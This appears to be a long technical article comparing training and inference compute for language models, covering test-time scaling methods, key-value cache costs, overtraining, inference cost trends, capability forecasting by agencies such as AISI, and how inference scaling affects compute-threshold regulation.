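In competition mathematics, the 8B model slightly outscored GPT-5 by generating about 110 times as many tokens. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, so outsiders cannot calculate the ratio of compute. The 8B model scored below GPT-5 on the other three tests. On two of them it also scored below Qwen3-235B, despite using roughly 60 times as many tokens as that model. Humanity's Last Exam requires specialist knowledge in many subjects, which a model cannot gain by making more attempts.

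Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion parameters per token, and its developers trained it and the 8B model on the same amount of text. The larger model therefore took only about 2.8 times as much training compute, although it has almost 30 times as many parameters in total. With a smaller budget of four first-round solutions, PaCoRe used 243,000 tokens and scored 88.1% on HMMT. That takes 2.8 times the inference compute of one answer from Qwen3-235B, not counting attention. The small model thus beat the larger one by trading training compute for inference compute at a rate of about one to one, but it was helped by what it had learned from stronger teachers. The full PaCoRe budget takes about 20 times the larger model's inference compute.

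PaCoRe also did better than voting while using far fewer tokens. The 8B model that Hu and colleagues started from reached 85.9% on HMMT with 16 votes, and 84.7% with 256 votes and 12.4 million tokens. Reading the other solutions can lead the model to a right answer that voting would miss. Hu and colleagues found that, as training went on, the model more often reached the right answer when every conclusion it had read was wrong. This does not contradict the result of Yue and colleagues, because the original model might also have found these answers with enough attempts.

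The larger models in these experiments each gave a single answer, but they can use the same methods. When Venkatraman and colleagues applied their method to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, rose from 37.8% to 59.3%.

### The 2023 rule and reasoning models

Villalobos and Atkinson published their estimates before any of these models existed. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla tested them on newer data as part of a study of proposed limits on training compute. He used published test runs from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He sorted the runs into bands by training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and then into eight bands by the number of tokens generated. For each combination, he averaged the ten best scores. He then drew a line through the averages to see how many tokens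 each group of models needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond.

Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude and concludes that it agrees with the 2023 rule. But 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, which is a difference of about 1.2 orders of magnitude. For a difference of 1.4, the models trained with less compute would have needed about 2.8 million tokens.

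The difference in inference compute is smaller than the difference in tokens, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If both groups were compute-optimal, ten times the training compute would mean about 3.2 times the parameters. The smaller models would then use 4.5 times as much inference compute as the larger ones, or about 0.7 OOM more. If both groups had trained on the same amount of text, the larger models would have ten times the parameters, and the difference would shrink to a factor of 1.4, or less than 0.2 OOM. The AlphaCode estimate that Ruiloba Portilla's figure resembles, 1.45 OOM, measured compute, not tokens. When his data are also measured in compute, making up for less training appears to take much less extra inference compute than under the 2023 rule.

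The width of the bands adds further uncertainty. Two models from bands one OOM apart can differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM. An increase of 1.2 OOM in tokens could therefore correspond to anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.3 OOM of tokens per OOM of training compute. For closed models, the training compute is also only an estimate. A second comparison in the study, on a test of reasoning over long texts, uses even wider bands. Models between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵.

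A larger problem is that the two groups probably contain different kinds of model. The token counts appear to be totals for all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, so 111,300 tokens come to about 560 per question, and 1.6 million to about 8,100. An answer of 560 tokens is typical of an ordinary model with a short chain of thought, while 8,100 tokens suggest a model trained to reason at length. If so, the comparison is between small reasoning models and large ordinary ones, and the small models' success is partly due to additional training or distillation from stronger teachers.

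Release dates support the same conclusion. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models score higher for the same number of tokens, and most models below 10²⁴ FLOP in Epoch AI's data barely beat guessing on this test. A model near that level that scores 70% is therefore likely to be recent and to have benefited from better data and methods. Comparing it with an older, larger model wrongly attributes several years of progress to longer answers.

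The study's general finding of diminishing returns has a similar weakness. In every half-year of data, the best scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, although on most tests this point moved upwards over time. But the two ends of each curve come from different models, and a model may write a lot because it is struggling, so the curves don't show where any one model would stop improving. They also cover only single attempts, without repeated sampling or aggregation.

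A cleaner comparison in the same study uses two models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger took about nine times as much compute to train. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and their compute per token differs much less, since the larger uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token and the smaller uses 3.6 billion. Users can set either model to low, medium or high reasoning effort.

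The larger model scored higher at every token budget. It uses only about 1.4 times as much compute per token, so the smaller model can write only about 40% more text for the same inference compute. That would probably not be enough to close a clear gap.

This does not settle whether the smaller model at high effort can match the larger one at low effort, which would directly test whether extra inference compute can make up for size. The answer probably depends on the task. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens, so extra reasoning did relatively little to help the smaller model catch up. On tau2-bench, which tests how well a model deals with customers and uses software tools, the smaller model gained more from extra tokens than the larger one.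 Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to benefit more on harder tests. Similarly, Snell and colleagues had found that their small model could keep up mainly on easier questions.

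## Counting memory, time and money

The exchange rates so far are based on arithmetic operations, so one token from a 70B model counts as ten from a 7B model. But companies that run language models pay for chips by the hour, and a chip generating text can spend most of its time fetching data from memory. Counting this time makes long answers from small models look much less economical.

### The key-value cache

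Attention relates each new token to all the earlier ones. In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, its key and its value. It compares the newest token with all the earlier keys, and the results determine how much weight each earlier value gets. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them at every step. The cache grows by the same amount with each token.

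Small models have large caches for their size. According to *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, although the model itself takes up only 1.2 GB. Qwen3-32B has about 53 times as many parameters but needs only 8 GB of cache for the same text. Across the Qwen3 family, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the cache size by only 1.18. The factor is 1.27 for Llama 3 and 1.55 for OPT, an older family from Meta.

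### Why chips wait for memory

To generate one token for one user, a chip has to read nearly every parameter from memory and uses each one for only two operations. A modern chip could do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* cites measurements of chips reaching 40–60% of their peak arithmetic speed during training but sometimes only about 1% when generating text. Reading a question is much more efficient because the model can process all the question's tokens at once.

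Companies reduce this waste by serving many users together. The chip reads the parameters once and produces the next token for every user in the batch. With thousands of users, each one's share of the time spent reading the parameters is negligible. But each user's text is different, so the chip has to read a separate cache for each user every time it produces a new token.

### The Kinetics cost model

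Sadhukhan and colleagues combine arithmetic and memory traffic in one figure, which they call equivalent FLOP. Let N be the number of parameters, k the number of answers, L the length of each answer in tokens, and Q the length of the question. Let s be the number of keys and values that the cache stores per token. The cost of answering one question is then

cost = 2kNL + r × k × s × L × (2Q + L) + h × s × L × (2Q + kL)

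The first term is the familiar 2N operations per token. It grows in proportion to the length of the answer.

The second term is the arithmetic for attention. Each new token needs a calculation for every token before it, so this term contains L². In many models, several parallel attention calculations share one set of stored keys and values, and r is the number of calculations that share each set.

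The third term is the time spent reading the cache. It also grows with L², because the chip reads the whole cache for each new token. The factor h converts bytes into operations, and equals the number of operations the chip could do in the time it takes to read one byte. The part for the question has no k, because all k answers can share one reading of the question's cache.

The model leaves out the time spent reading the parameters, assuming that a large batch of users shares it. It also adds arithmetic and memory time together, although a chip can do some of both at once. When Sadhukhan and colleagues counted only the slower of the two, they got similar results, with larger models doing slightly better.

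The table shows the formula's results for one answer of 32,000 tokens to a question short enough to ignore. The assumed value of h is 300, and the assumed value of r is 2 for the smaller model and 8 for the larger one.

| Cost (10¹⁵ equivalent FLOP) | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with the parameters | 0.04 | 2.0 | 53 |
| Arithmetic for attention | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9 |
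| Reading the cache | 17 | 38 | 2.3 |
| Total | 17 | 41 | 2.4 |

By the 2N formula, the small model could write 53 such answers with the compute the large model uses for one. When memory traffic is also counted, the small model can write only two.

Writing one longer answer favours the small model even less. By the 2N formula, 8,000 tokens from a 14B model take as much compute as 28,000 tokens from a 4B model (Sadhukhan and colleagues give 24,000). But if reading the cache uses most of the resources, the 4B model can write only about 9,000 tokens with the same resources, which leaves it hardly any extra room to reason.

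### When a larger model is the better purchase

Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B on two years of AIME problems and on 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They either limited the length of a single chain of thought or varied the number of separate attempts. For each budget, they looked for the model that solved the most problems.

On AIME 2024, the 14B model beat the 4B and 8B models even at budgets where accuracy was below 40%. The 0.6B model was the best choice only at budgets where almost no problems were solved. Chains of thought longer than 10,000 tokens were a good use of the budget only for the 14B and 32B models. With separate attempts, it was similarly better to move to a larger model up to 14B, and then to add attempts until the gains levelled off. Choosing models with the new cost model, rather than by counting arithmetic alone, reduced the resources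 needed to reach a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

The 14B threshold is specific to Qwen3. For Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was 7B. Sadhukhan and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to the 7B model's unusually small cache, which takes 1.75 GB for 32,000 tokens, compared with 4.5 GB for Qwen3-8B. The next distilled model up has twice as many parameters but 3.4 times as much cache. Developers can therefore make a small model better suited to long reasoning by designing it with a small cache.

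Two features of the experiments limit how far the result applies. Separate attempts are scored by coverage, which leaves out the work of recognising the right answer. The calculations also assume a data centre with many users, where one read of the parameters can serve several users at once. On a personal computer with one user, the chip has to read all the parameters for each token that user generates. At two bytes per parameter, that means reading 64 GB per token for Qwen3-32B and 1.2 GB for Qwen3-0.6B, not counting the cache. Sadhukhan and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models may be the better choice in that setting.

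### Reading only part of the cache

If inference spends most of its time reading the whole cache for every token, sparse attention can help by reading less of it. At each step, the model uses only a limited number B of earlier tokens, so the total amount read grows with L × B instead of L².

The difficulty is to find the right tokens without reading them all. Sadhukhan and colleagues first tested an ideal version that always finds the most relevant tokens and counts no cost for the search. They then tested a practical version, block top-k attention:

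1. The software divides the cache into blocks of neighbouring tokens.
2. It stores the average of the keys in each block.
3. For each new token, it compares these averages with what the model is looking for.
4. The chip reads only the blocks that match best.

On AIME 2024, the practical version raised accuracy by up to 45 percentage points at small budgets and matched full attention's accuracy with about one-ninth of the resources. A simpler method that reads only the most recent tokens did poorly. The reported gains are probably larger than a user would get, because Sadhukhan and colleagues chose the best settings for each problem after seeing how well each one worked.

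Small models benefit most from sparse attention. In the example of the 32,000-token answer, if each model reads only 1,024 earlier tokens at every step, the cost falls from 17 to about 1.1 for the 0.6B model and from 41 to about 4.6 for the 32B model, not counting the search for those tokens. The large model's answer then costs about four times as much as the small model's, instead of 2.4 times. In the experiments, sparse attention made the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models the best choice over a wider range of budgets.

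### One long chain or many short answers

Two ways of generating the same number of tokens can differ greatly in cost and delay. Suppose a model generates 32,000 tokens, either as one chain of thought or as 32 separate answers of 1,000 tokens each. The 2N formula gives the same compute for both. Both also need the same cache by the end, since the 32 short caches together cover 32,000 tokens.

The chip has to read 32 times as much data from the cache for the long chain as for the separate answers. On average, each new token in the chain has about 16,000 tokens before it, while each token in a separate answer has about 500.

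The user also waits longer for one long chain than for 32 separate answers. The model has to finish each token before it starts the next, so at 50 tokens per second the chain takes almost 11 minutes. If the chip has room to write all 32 answers simultaneously at that speed, they take 20 seconds, plus the time to choose among them. But separate answers cannot build on each other's results, and choosing may require a verifier. Methods such as PaCoRe work in parallel within each round, but each round has to wait for the one before, so their waiting time falls between the two.

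Adding chips to speed up a single chain of reasoning is inefficient. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measured reasoning models of 1.5B, 7B and 14B on MATH problems. Dividing the 14B model among four chips made it only 1.7 times as fast on average, so each token used about 2.4 times as much chip time. The 1.5B models became slower, probably because the chips spent too much time waiting for each other.

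Speculative decoding, in which a simple program guesses the next few tokens and the model checks them all at once, worked better. It reduced the delay for every model, even though the program guessed only by looking for repeated phrases. These results are preliminary and come from one set of problems and one type of chip.

### Choosing a model's size before training

Sadhukhan and colleagues compare models that are already trained. A developer who has not yet trained a model can also choose a smaller one and use the saved compute to train it on more text. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* looks for the combination of model size and amount of training text that reaches a given loss with the least total compute for training and inference. For example, a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13B model and expects to process two trillion tokens at inference would use 17% less total compute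 by training a 7B model on more text.

The same study trained 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters to test whether small models keep improving with so much text. The smallest, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But it improved more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs predicted, so such formulas overestimate the benefit of overtraining.

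The study also estimates costs in money. It assumes that chips run at 50% of their peak speed in training and 1% when they generate text, so each operation takes 50 times as much chip time in generation as in training. For a model with the quality of a compute-optimal 70B model and two trillion tokens of use, the usual Chinchilla recipe takes 1.3% more compute than the best choice but costs 36% more. Counting money therefore strengthens the case for small models, the opposite of the effect of counting memory in *Kinetics*.

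The reason is the length of the answers. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* assumes 70-token questions and 215-token answers, and the same 1% efficiency for all models and text lengths. In such a short exchange, most of the data that a chip reads for a single user is parameters, and a small model has fewer of them. In a 32,000-token answer for one of thousands of users, most of the data read for that user is cache, and a small model's cache is nearly as large as a large model's.

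### How much to spend on training

Epoch AI argued that AI companies should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference, because they can trade one for the other. It started with a rough comparison. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model took about 10 trillion tokens, and each needed three times as much compute as a token of inference, so training used as much compute as generating about 30 trillion tokens.

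Under the rule described earlier, one order of magnitude of training compute replaces α orders of magnitude of inference compute, and total compute is lowest when training uses α times as much as inference. The two amounts would differ by more than a factor of ten only if α were below 0.1 or above 10, which Epoch AI considers unlikely given the exchange rates that Villalobos and Atkinson found.

Epoch AI leaves out memory limits, which it considers less significant. The same calculation works for money if each kind of compute has a constant price. With α = 1, a company should spend equal amounts of money on training and inference. If an operation costs 50 times as much in inference, as in the previous example, the company would use one-fiftieth as many operations for inference as for training.

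Long chains of thought also change α. Suppose that ten times as many tokens replace ten times as much training. If the tokens form one long chain and reading the cache accounts for most of the cost, they cost up to a hundred times as much. α is then 2, and training should take two-thirds of the budget. If the tokens are split among separate answers of fixed length, their cost grows tenfold and α stays at 1. The 2023 estimate of 1.45 for AlphaCode is also based on separate samples, so memory costs affect it less than they would affect an estimate for longer reasoning.

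### The case for small, overtrained models

In April 2026, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* extended this kind of planning to repeated sampling. It sets one limit on training compute, 6ND, and another on inference compute, 2Nk. A model half the size may therefore train on twice as much text and generate twice as many answers. To estimate the benefit, the paper adds a term for the number of answers to the Chinchilla formula:

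L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

Here L measures how far the model is from solving the task within k attempts, and G and γ are constants fitted to the data. (This α is an exponent, unrelated to the exchange rate above.) A second method predicts coverage directly and accounts for differences in question difficulty. Both methods give much smaller models and much more training text than the Chinchilla ratio does.

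The experiments used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 new overtrained models used to test the predictions. Under the same limits, the best overtrained model beat the best conventionally trained one on all eight tasks. The table shows three of these tasks.

| Task | Overtrained model | Coverage | Conventional model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 37M | 49.9% | 455M | 27.3% |
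| Simple reasoning | 37M | 57.9% | 901M | 18.4% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 37M | 1.4% | 901M | 0.3% |

The 37M model could make about 27 attempts with this inference budget, while the 901M model could make only one. The 6ND formula implies that the 37M model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the 455M model on about 21.

The advantage remained after fine-tuning on the tasks, although the recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a fine-tuned 84M model scored 66.8%, compared with 57.6% for a conventional 347M model. Earlier research had found that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, which may explain the smaller benefit.

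### Why the recommendations differ

*Kinetics* recommends larger models and the April 2026 paper recommends smaller ones, but most of the disagreement disappears once their assumptions are compared.

| | *Kinetics* | *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | which finished model to run | which model to train |
| Training compute | not counted | limited |
| Inference cost | arithmetic and cache | 2N per attempt |
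| Answers | up to 32,000 tokens | a word or a short phrase |
| Models | 0.6B to 32B | up to 0.9B |

Answer length has the largest effect on the resources needed. Suppose Qwen3-0.6B gives 27 answers of ten tokens each to a 50-token question. By the *Kinetics* formula, reading the cache counts for about a fifth as much as the arithmetic with the parameters. For one 32,000-token answer, it counts for more than 400 times as much as the arithmetic. The 2Nk formula is therefore a reasonable approximation for the short tasks in the April 2026 paper but not for long reasoning. The paper leaves a more realistic formula to future work.

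Training compute accounts for another part of the difference. Because all the Qwen3 models were trained on the same amount of text, the 14B model took about 23 times as much training compute as the 0.6B model. Someone who downloads the models can ignore this, but a developer with a fixed budget would have to train the 14B model on much less text, which would make it weaker than the one in the *Kinetics* experiments.

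Both studies measure repeated sampling by coverage, which assumes perfect selection, so this assumption does not explain their disagreement. It makes both studies overstate the benefit of extra attempts. It probably favours the small models in the April 2026 paper most, because they make many attempts and most of their answers are wrong.

Neither study shows how large to make a small reasoning model that has a fixed training budget and will write tens of thousands of tokens per answer. Accounting for the cache favours a larger model than the April 2026 paper recommends, while the limit on training compute favours a smaller one than *Kinetics* recommends. Sparse attention or a smaller cache would strengthen the case for small models.

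### Measuring chips by the work they can do

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the connections between them as well as by their arithmetic speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. In Qwen3-32B, the cache for a text of that length would take about 64 GB, as much memory as the model's parameters.

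By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 chip can do eight times as much work as its older H200, a much larger difference than in peak arithmetic speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), also by Li, applies the index to all AI chips sold. Their total capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Long answers have therefore become cheaper faster than one would estimate from arithmetic capacity alone.

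The index is a calculation of what the hardware could do. The iXBT article reports that in a test with Kimi K3, a large open model, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the next generation of Nvidia chips should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

### How long the extra cost lasts

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that paying for extra inference on every question will be a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his argument and disputes part of it.

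Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by enabling them to make good use of longer answers, so developers get the benefit only if they also pay for those answers. He adds that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently, citing two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second gain was about half as large, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match the hundredfold increase in inference. If training is this inefficient, further progress has to come from inference, which developers cannot pay for in advance.

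Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often require more steps, and that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve with it. But Epoch AI has little confidence in the factor of 10,000, because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and better training algorithms can more than double the slope.

Its main objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, very roughly by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because each GPT-5.2 token cost more, the total cost fell by a factor of only about three in those eight months, or about five a year. Smaller models trained on the answers of larger ones, more concise reasoning, and better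 software and chips all contribute. At a factor of 10 a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

Epoch AI also cautions that models below a certain size may never become good general agents, and that heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models.

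The two positions are largely compatible. Ord is concerned with the most capable systems at any time, whose users keep moving on to harder tasks, while Epoch AI's figures describe a task that stays the same. Falling costs do not necessarily strengthen the case for replacing a larger model with a small one. Better chips make both models cheaper, and distillation and more concise reasoning help only if they improve the small model more than the large one.

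Whether the total cost is affordable depends on what the alternative costs, such as paying a person to do the task. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research separates using more compute on the same task from using more compute because the task is larger. It estimates that, for tasks of the length that a model completes half the time, leading models cost about 3% as much as a person, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. At 3%, a model could use some extra inference and still cost less than a person, but a 32-fold increase, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, would make the two cost about the same.

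Prices could also rise for a time. Epoch AI expects that, if present trends continue, compute will soon run short for work with long contexts, which needs the most cache. The most capable models would then become more expensive to use, and everyday users would switch to smaller ones. The shortage would also affect small models that need very long answers to match larger ones.

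## What the equivalence means for testing models and for compute thresholds

A company with millions of users has to keep each answer cheap, but someone testing a model may need only a few thousand answers and can spend far more on each. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson suggested using this difference to forecast AI capabilities. If extra inference can replace 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of training compute on some tasks, a tester can use today's best model to get an idea of what the next generation will do before anyone has trained it.

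This trade-off also causes problems for laws that use training compute to decide which models need oversight. A model below the legal threshold might perform like one above it if its user pays for enough inference.

### Forecasting with a larger budget

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much more agents can do with a larger token budget. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests from March 2026, run with the security company Irregular, in which agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the agents solve another 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so ten attempts at each of 80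 tasks would cost around $8,000.

A later study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the results as time horizons. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

| 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
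| The frontier at the time of the study | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sixfold or sevenfold increase takes 12 to 13 months. If the trend continues, testing a model with 20 times the usual budget would therefore show roughly what models will be able to do with the usual budget a year later.

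One pair of results from Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison fits the argument. GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting matched o4-mini at its high setting for about a third of the cost, so the o4-mini run would have given a fair idea of what a cheaper run could do eight months later. But Epoch AI picked this single pair afterwards to illustrate falling costs, so it is weak evidence of how often such forecasts succeed.

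Other results count against the method. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. Earlier models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes, so with a larger budget they mostly produced more failed work. Testing them with 50 million tokens would have given little warning of how well newer models use the same budget. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test, so a forecast may be right about average performance but wrong about a particular task.

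The benefit of extra inference also depends on the subject. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget, so more inference could not have shown what a better model would score. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In such areas, a high-compute test of today's model is more useful as a rough minimum for later models' performance than as a prediction of their maximum.

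### One model, two programs

A test result also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model with two harnesses, the programs that pass each game to the model and carry out its moves.

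With the Standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
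| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The run that scored 99.9% cost less than the one that scored 62.7%, so extra inference compute does not explain the difference. On games that both harnesses solved at the same effort setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens overall than the Standard harness, probably because Astra did not have to work out the same things again. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

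ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with its maker's own software. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, to this mistake, which TNW had also made. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

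This also tests forecasting. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations improved Sol's results. Tripling 7.8% would give about 23%, although OpenAI may have started from a different figure. A tester who gave Sol the better software in July would have come closer to Astra's September scores but would still have missed most of the improvement.

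A test's limits can also hide a model's abilities. No model completed *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack that AISI expects to take a human expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would need, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that a performance curve may flatten only because the test limits turns or time.

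Irregular proposes choosing a budget by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Suppose ten attempts at $2 each bring one success, ten at $10 bring six, and ten at $20 bring seven. The cost per success is then $20, about $17 and about $29, respectively. The $10 budget is the most economical, but a tester looking for dangerous abilities should also try the $20 budget, since an attacker with a valuable target might be willing to pay $29 per success.

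### Ord's argument about thresholds

The EU AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ FLOP, as did a US executive order that is no longer in force. Such thresholds let a regulator concentrate on a few models. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that these thresholds become less reliable when users can improve a model by paying for more inference.

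In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. The example relies on a rule of thumb from Ord's earlier essay for Forethought, that each order of magnitude of inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute, so four are worth 2.8. By the same rule, the model would need about 27 times the inference compute to perform like one trained at the EU threshold, and about 700 times to perform like one trained at the Californian threshold.

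Using 10,000 times as much inference compute per answer is practical only for a small number of questions. A compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has about 91 billion parameters and normally uses 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. With 10,000 times that amount per answer, a thousand questions would take about 0.2% of the model's training compute. A service answering 300 million questions a day this way would use about 550 times the training compute daily.

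Ord concludes that stolen or freely downloadable models become less attractive to someone who wants to run a large service, because that person still has to pay for all the inference. But he also concludes that someone who needs only a few good answers, for example about making a chemical or biological weapon, could get them from a larger number of models.

The example's weak point is how much training compute it assumes extra inference can replace. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combined techniques to save at most around 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of training compute on most tasks. Ord accepts that current methods often level off, but points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on an earlier set of ARC puzzles. These are different models with different training, however, so the comparison does not show that either could make good use of a 10,000-fold increase.

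Ord's position has softened. In February 2025 he wrote of inference scaling "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds. In October he described it as complicating the strategy, and argued that regulators need not abandon thresholds, since models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable.

### Inference that becomes training data

A developer can also use the extra inference before release, to produce better training data. The extra compute is then needed once instead of for every question. Ord uses DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero to explain how much a model might improve this way. Its network started with no knowledge of the game. Like the Hex players, the program used search to play better than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves selected by the search and the results of the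 games, and repeated the search and training many times.

After 40 days, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The second figure is about the level of a human professional, so the network had learned to play without search much of what it first needed search to find. A language model might improve similarly by learning to give directly the answers it previously reached only through long reasoning. Ord warns that the process might soon level off, and noted in October 2025 that AI companies had not yet visibly made it work for language models.

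According to Ord, inference used in this way counts as training compute under the EU AI Act, so a large enough programme would cross the threshold. But oversight starts only when a company places the model on the EU market. Until then, it could use a much stronger model internally without outsiders knowing. Ord therefore favours requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their plans for improving them.

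Counting this compute also adds little toward a compute threshold when a developer needs only a modest amount of data from a stronger model. By the earlier estimate, generating the examples used to train PaCoRe's 8B model would take less than a two-thousandth of the EU threshold.

### How far diminishing returns protect a threshold

Ruiloba Portilla examined both arguments for a proposed international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement, proposed by the research institute MIRI's Technical Governance Team, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and oversight for those above 10²² FLOP. He concludes that diminishing returns weaken Ord's argument about deployment, because a model with a given amount of training can gain only so much from more tokens.

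Ruiloba Portilla and Ord nearly agree on the exchange rate between training and inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla's figure is 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference for each OOM of training, though Ruiloba Portilla's own token counts give about 1.2. Ord's rule that one OOM of inference is worth 0.7 OOM of training gives 1/0.7, or about 1.43. They differ on how far the exchange can continue. Ord's example needs almost 3 OOM, while the GPQA Diamond comparison in the August 2026 data covers one.

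That comparison cannot settle the question, and Ruiloba Portilla himself says the data are too sparse to show whether returns are diminishing more slowly for models with the same training compute. Newer models can usually use more tokens before their scores stop rising, so a limit that is safe today might not remain safe.

His finding that models with more training score higher at every token budget can help a regulator identify which models are likely to be strongest. It does not rule out Ord's concern that a smaller model could match a larger one by using a much larger token budget. The evidence supports using training compute to choose which models to examine first, but not treating every model below a threshold as safe.

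Ruiloba Portilla considers Ord's second argument harder to answer. He estimates that the cost of running one standard collection of tests has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging his data give factors from 27 to 32,000. If reasoning becomes that much cheaper, so does using it to produce training data. He found no direct evidence that companies are repeatedly training models the way AlphaGo Zero learned.

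### A margin for later improvements

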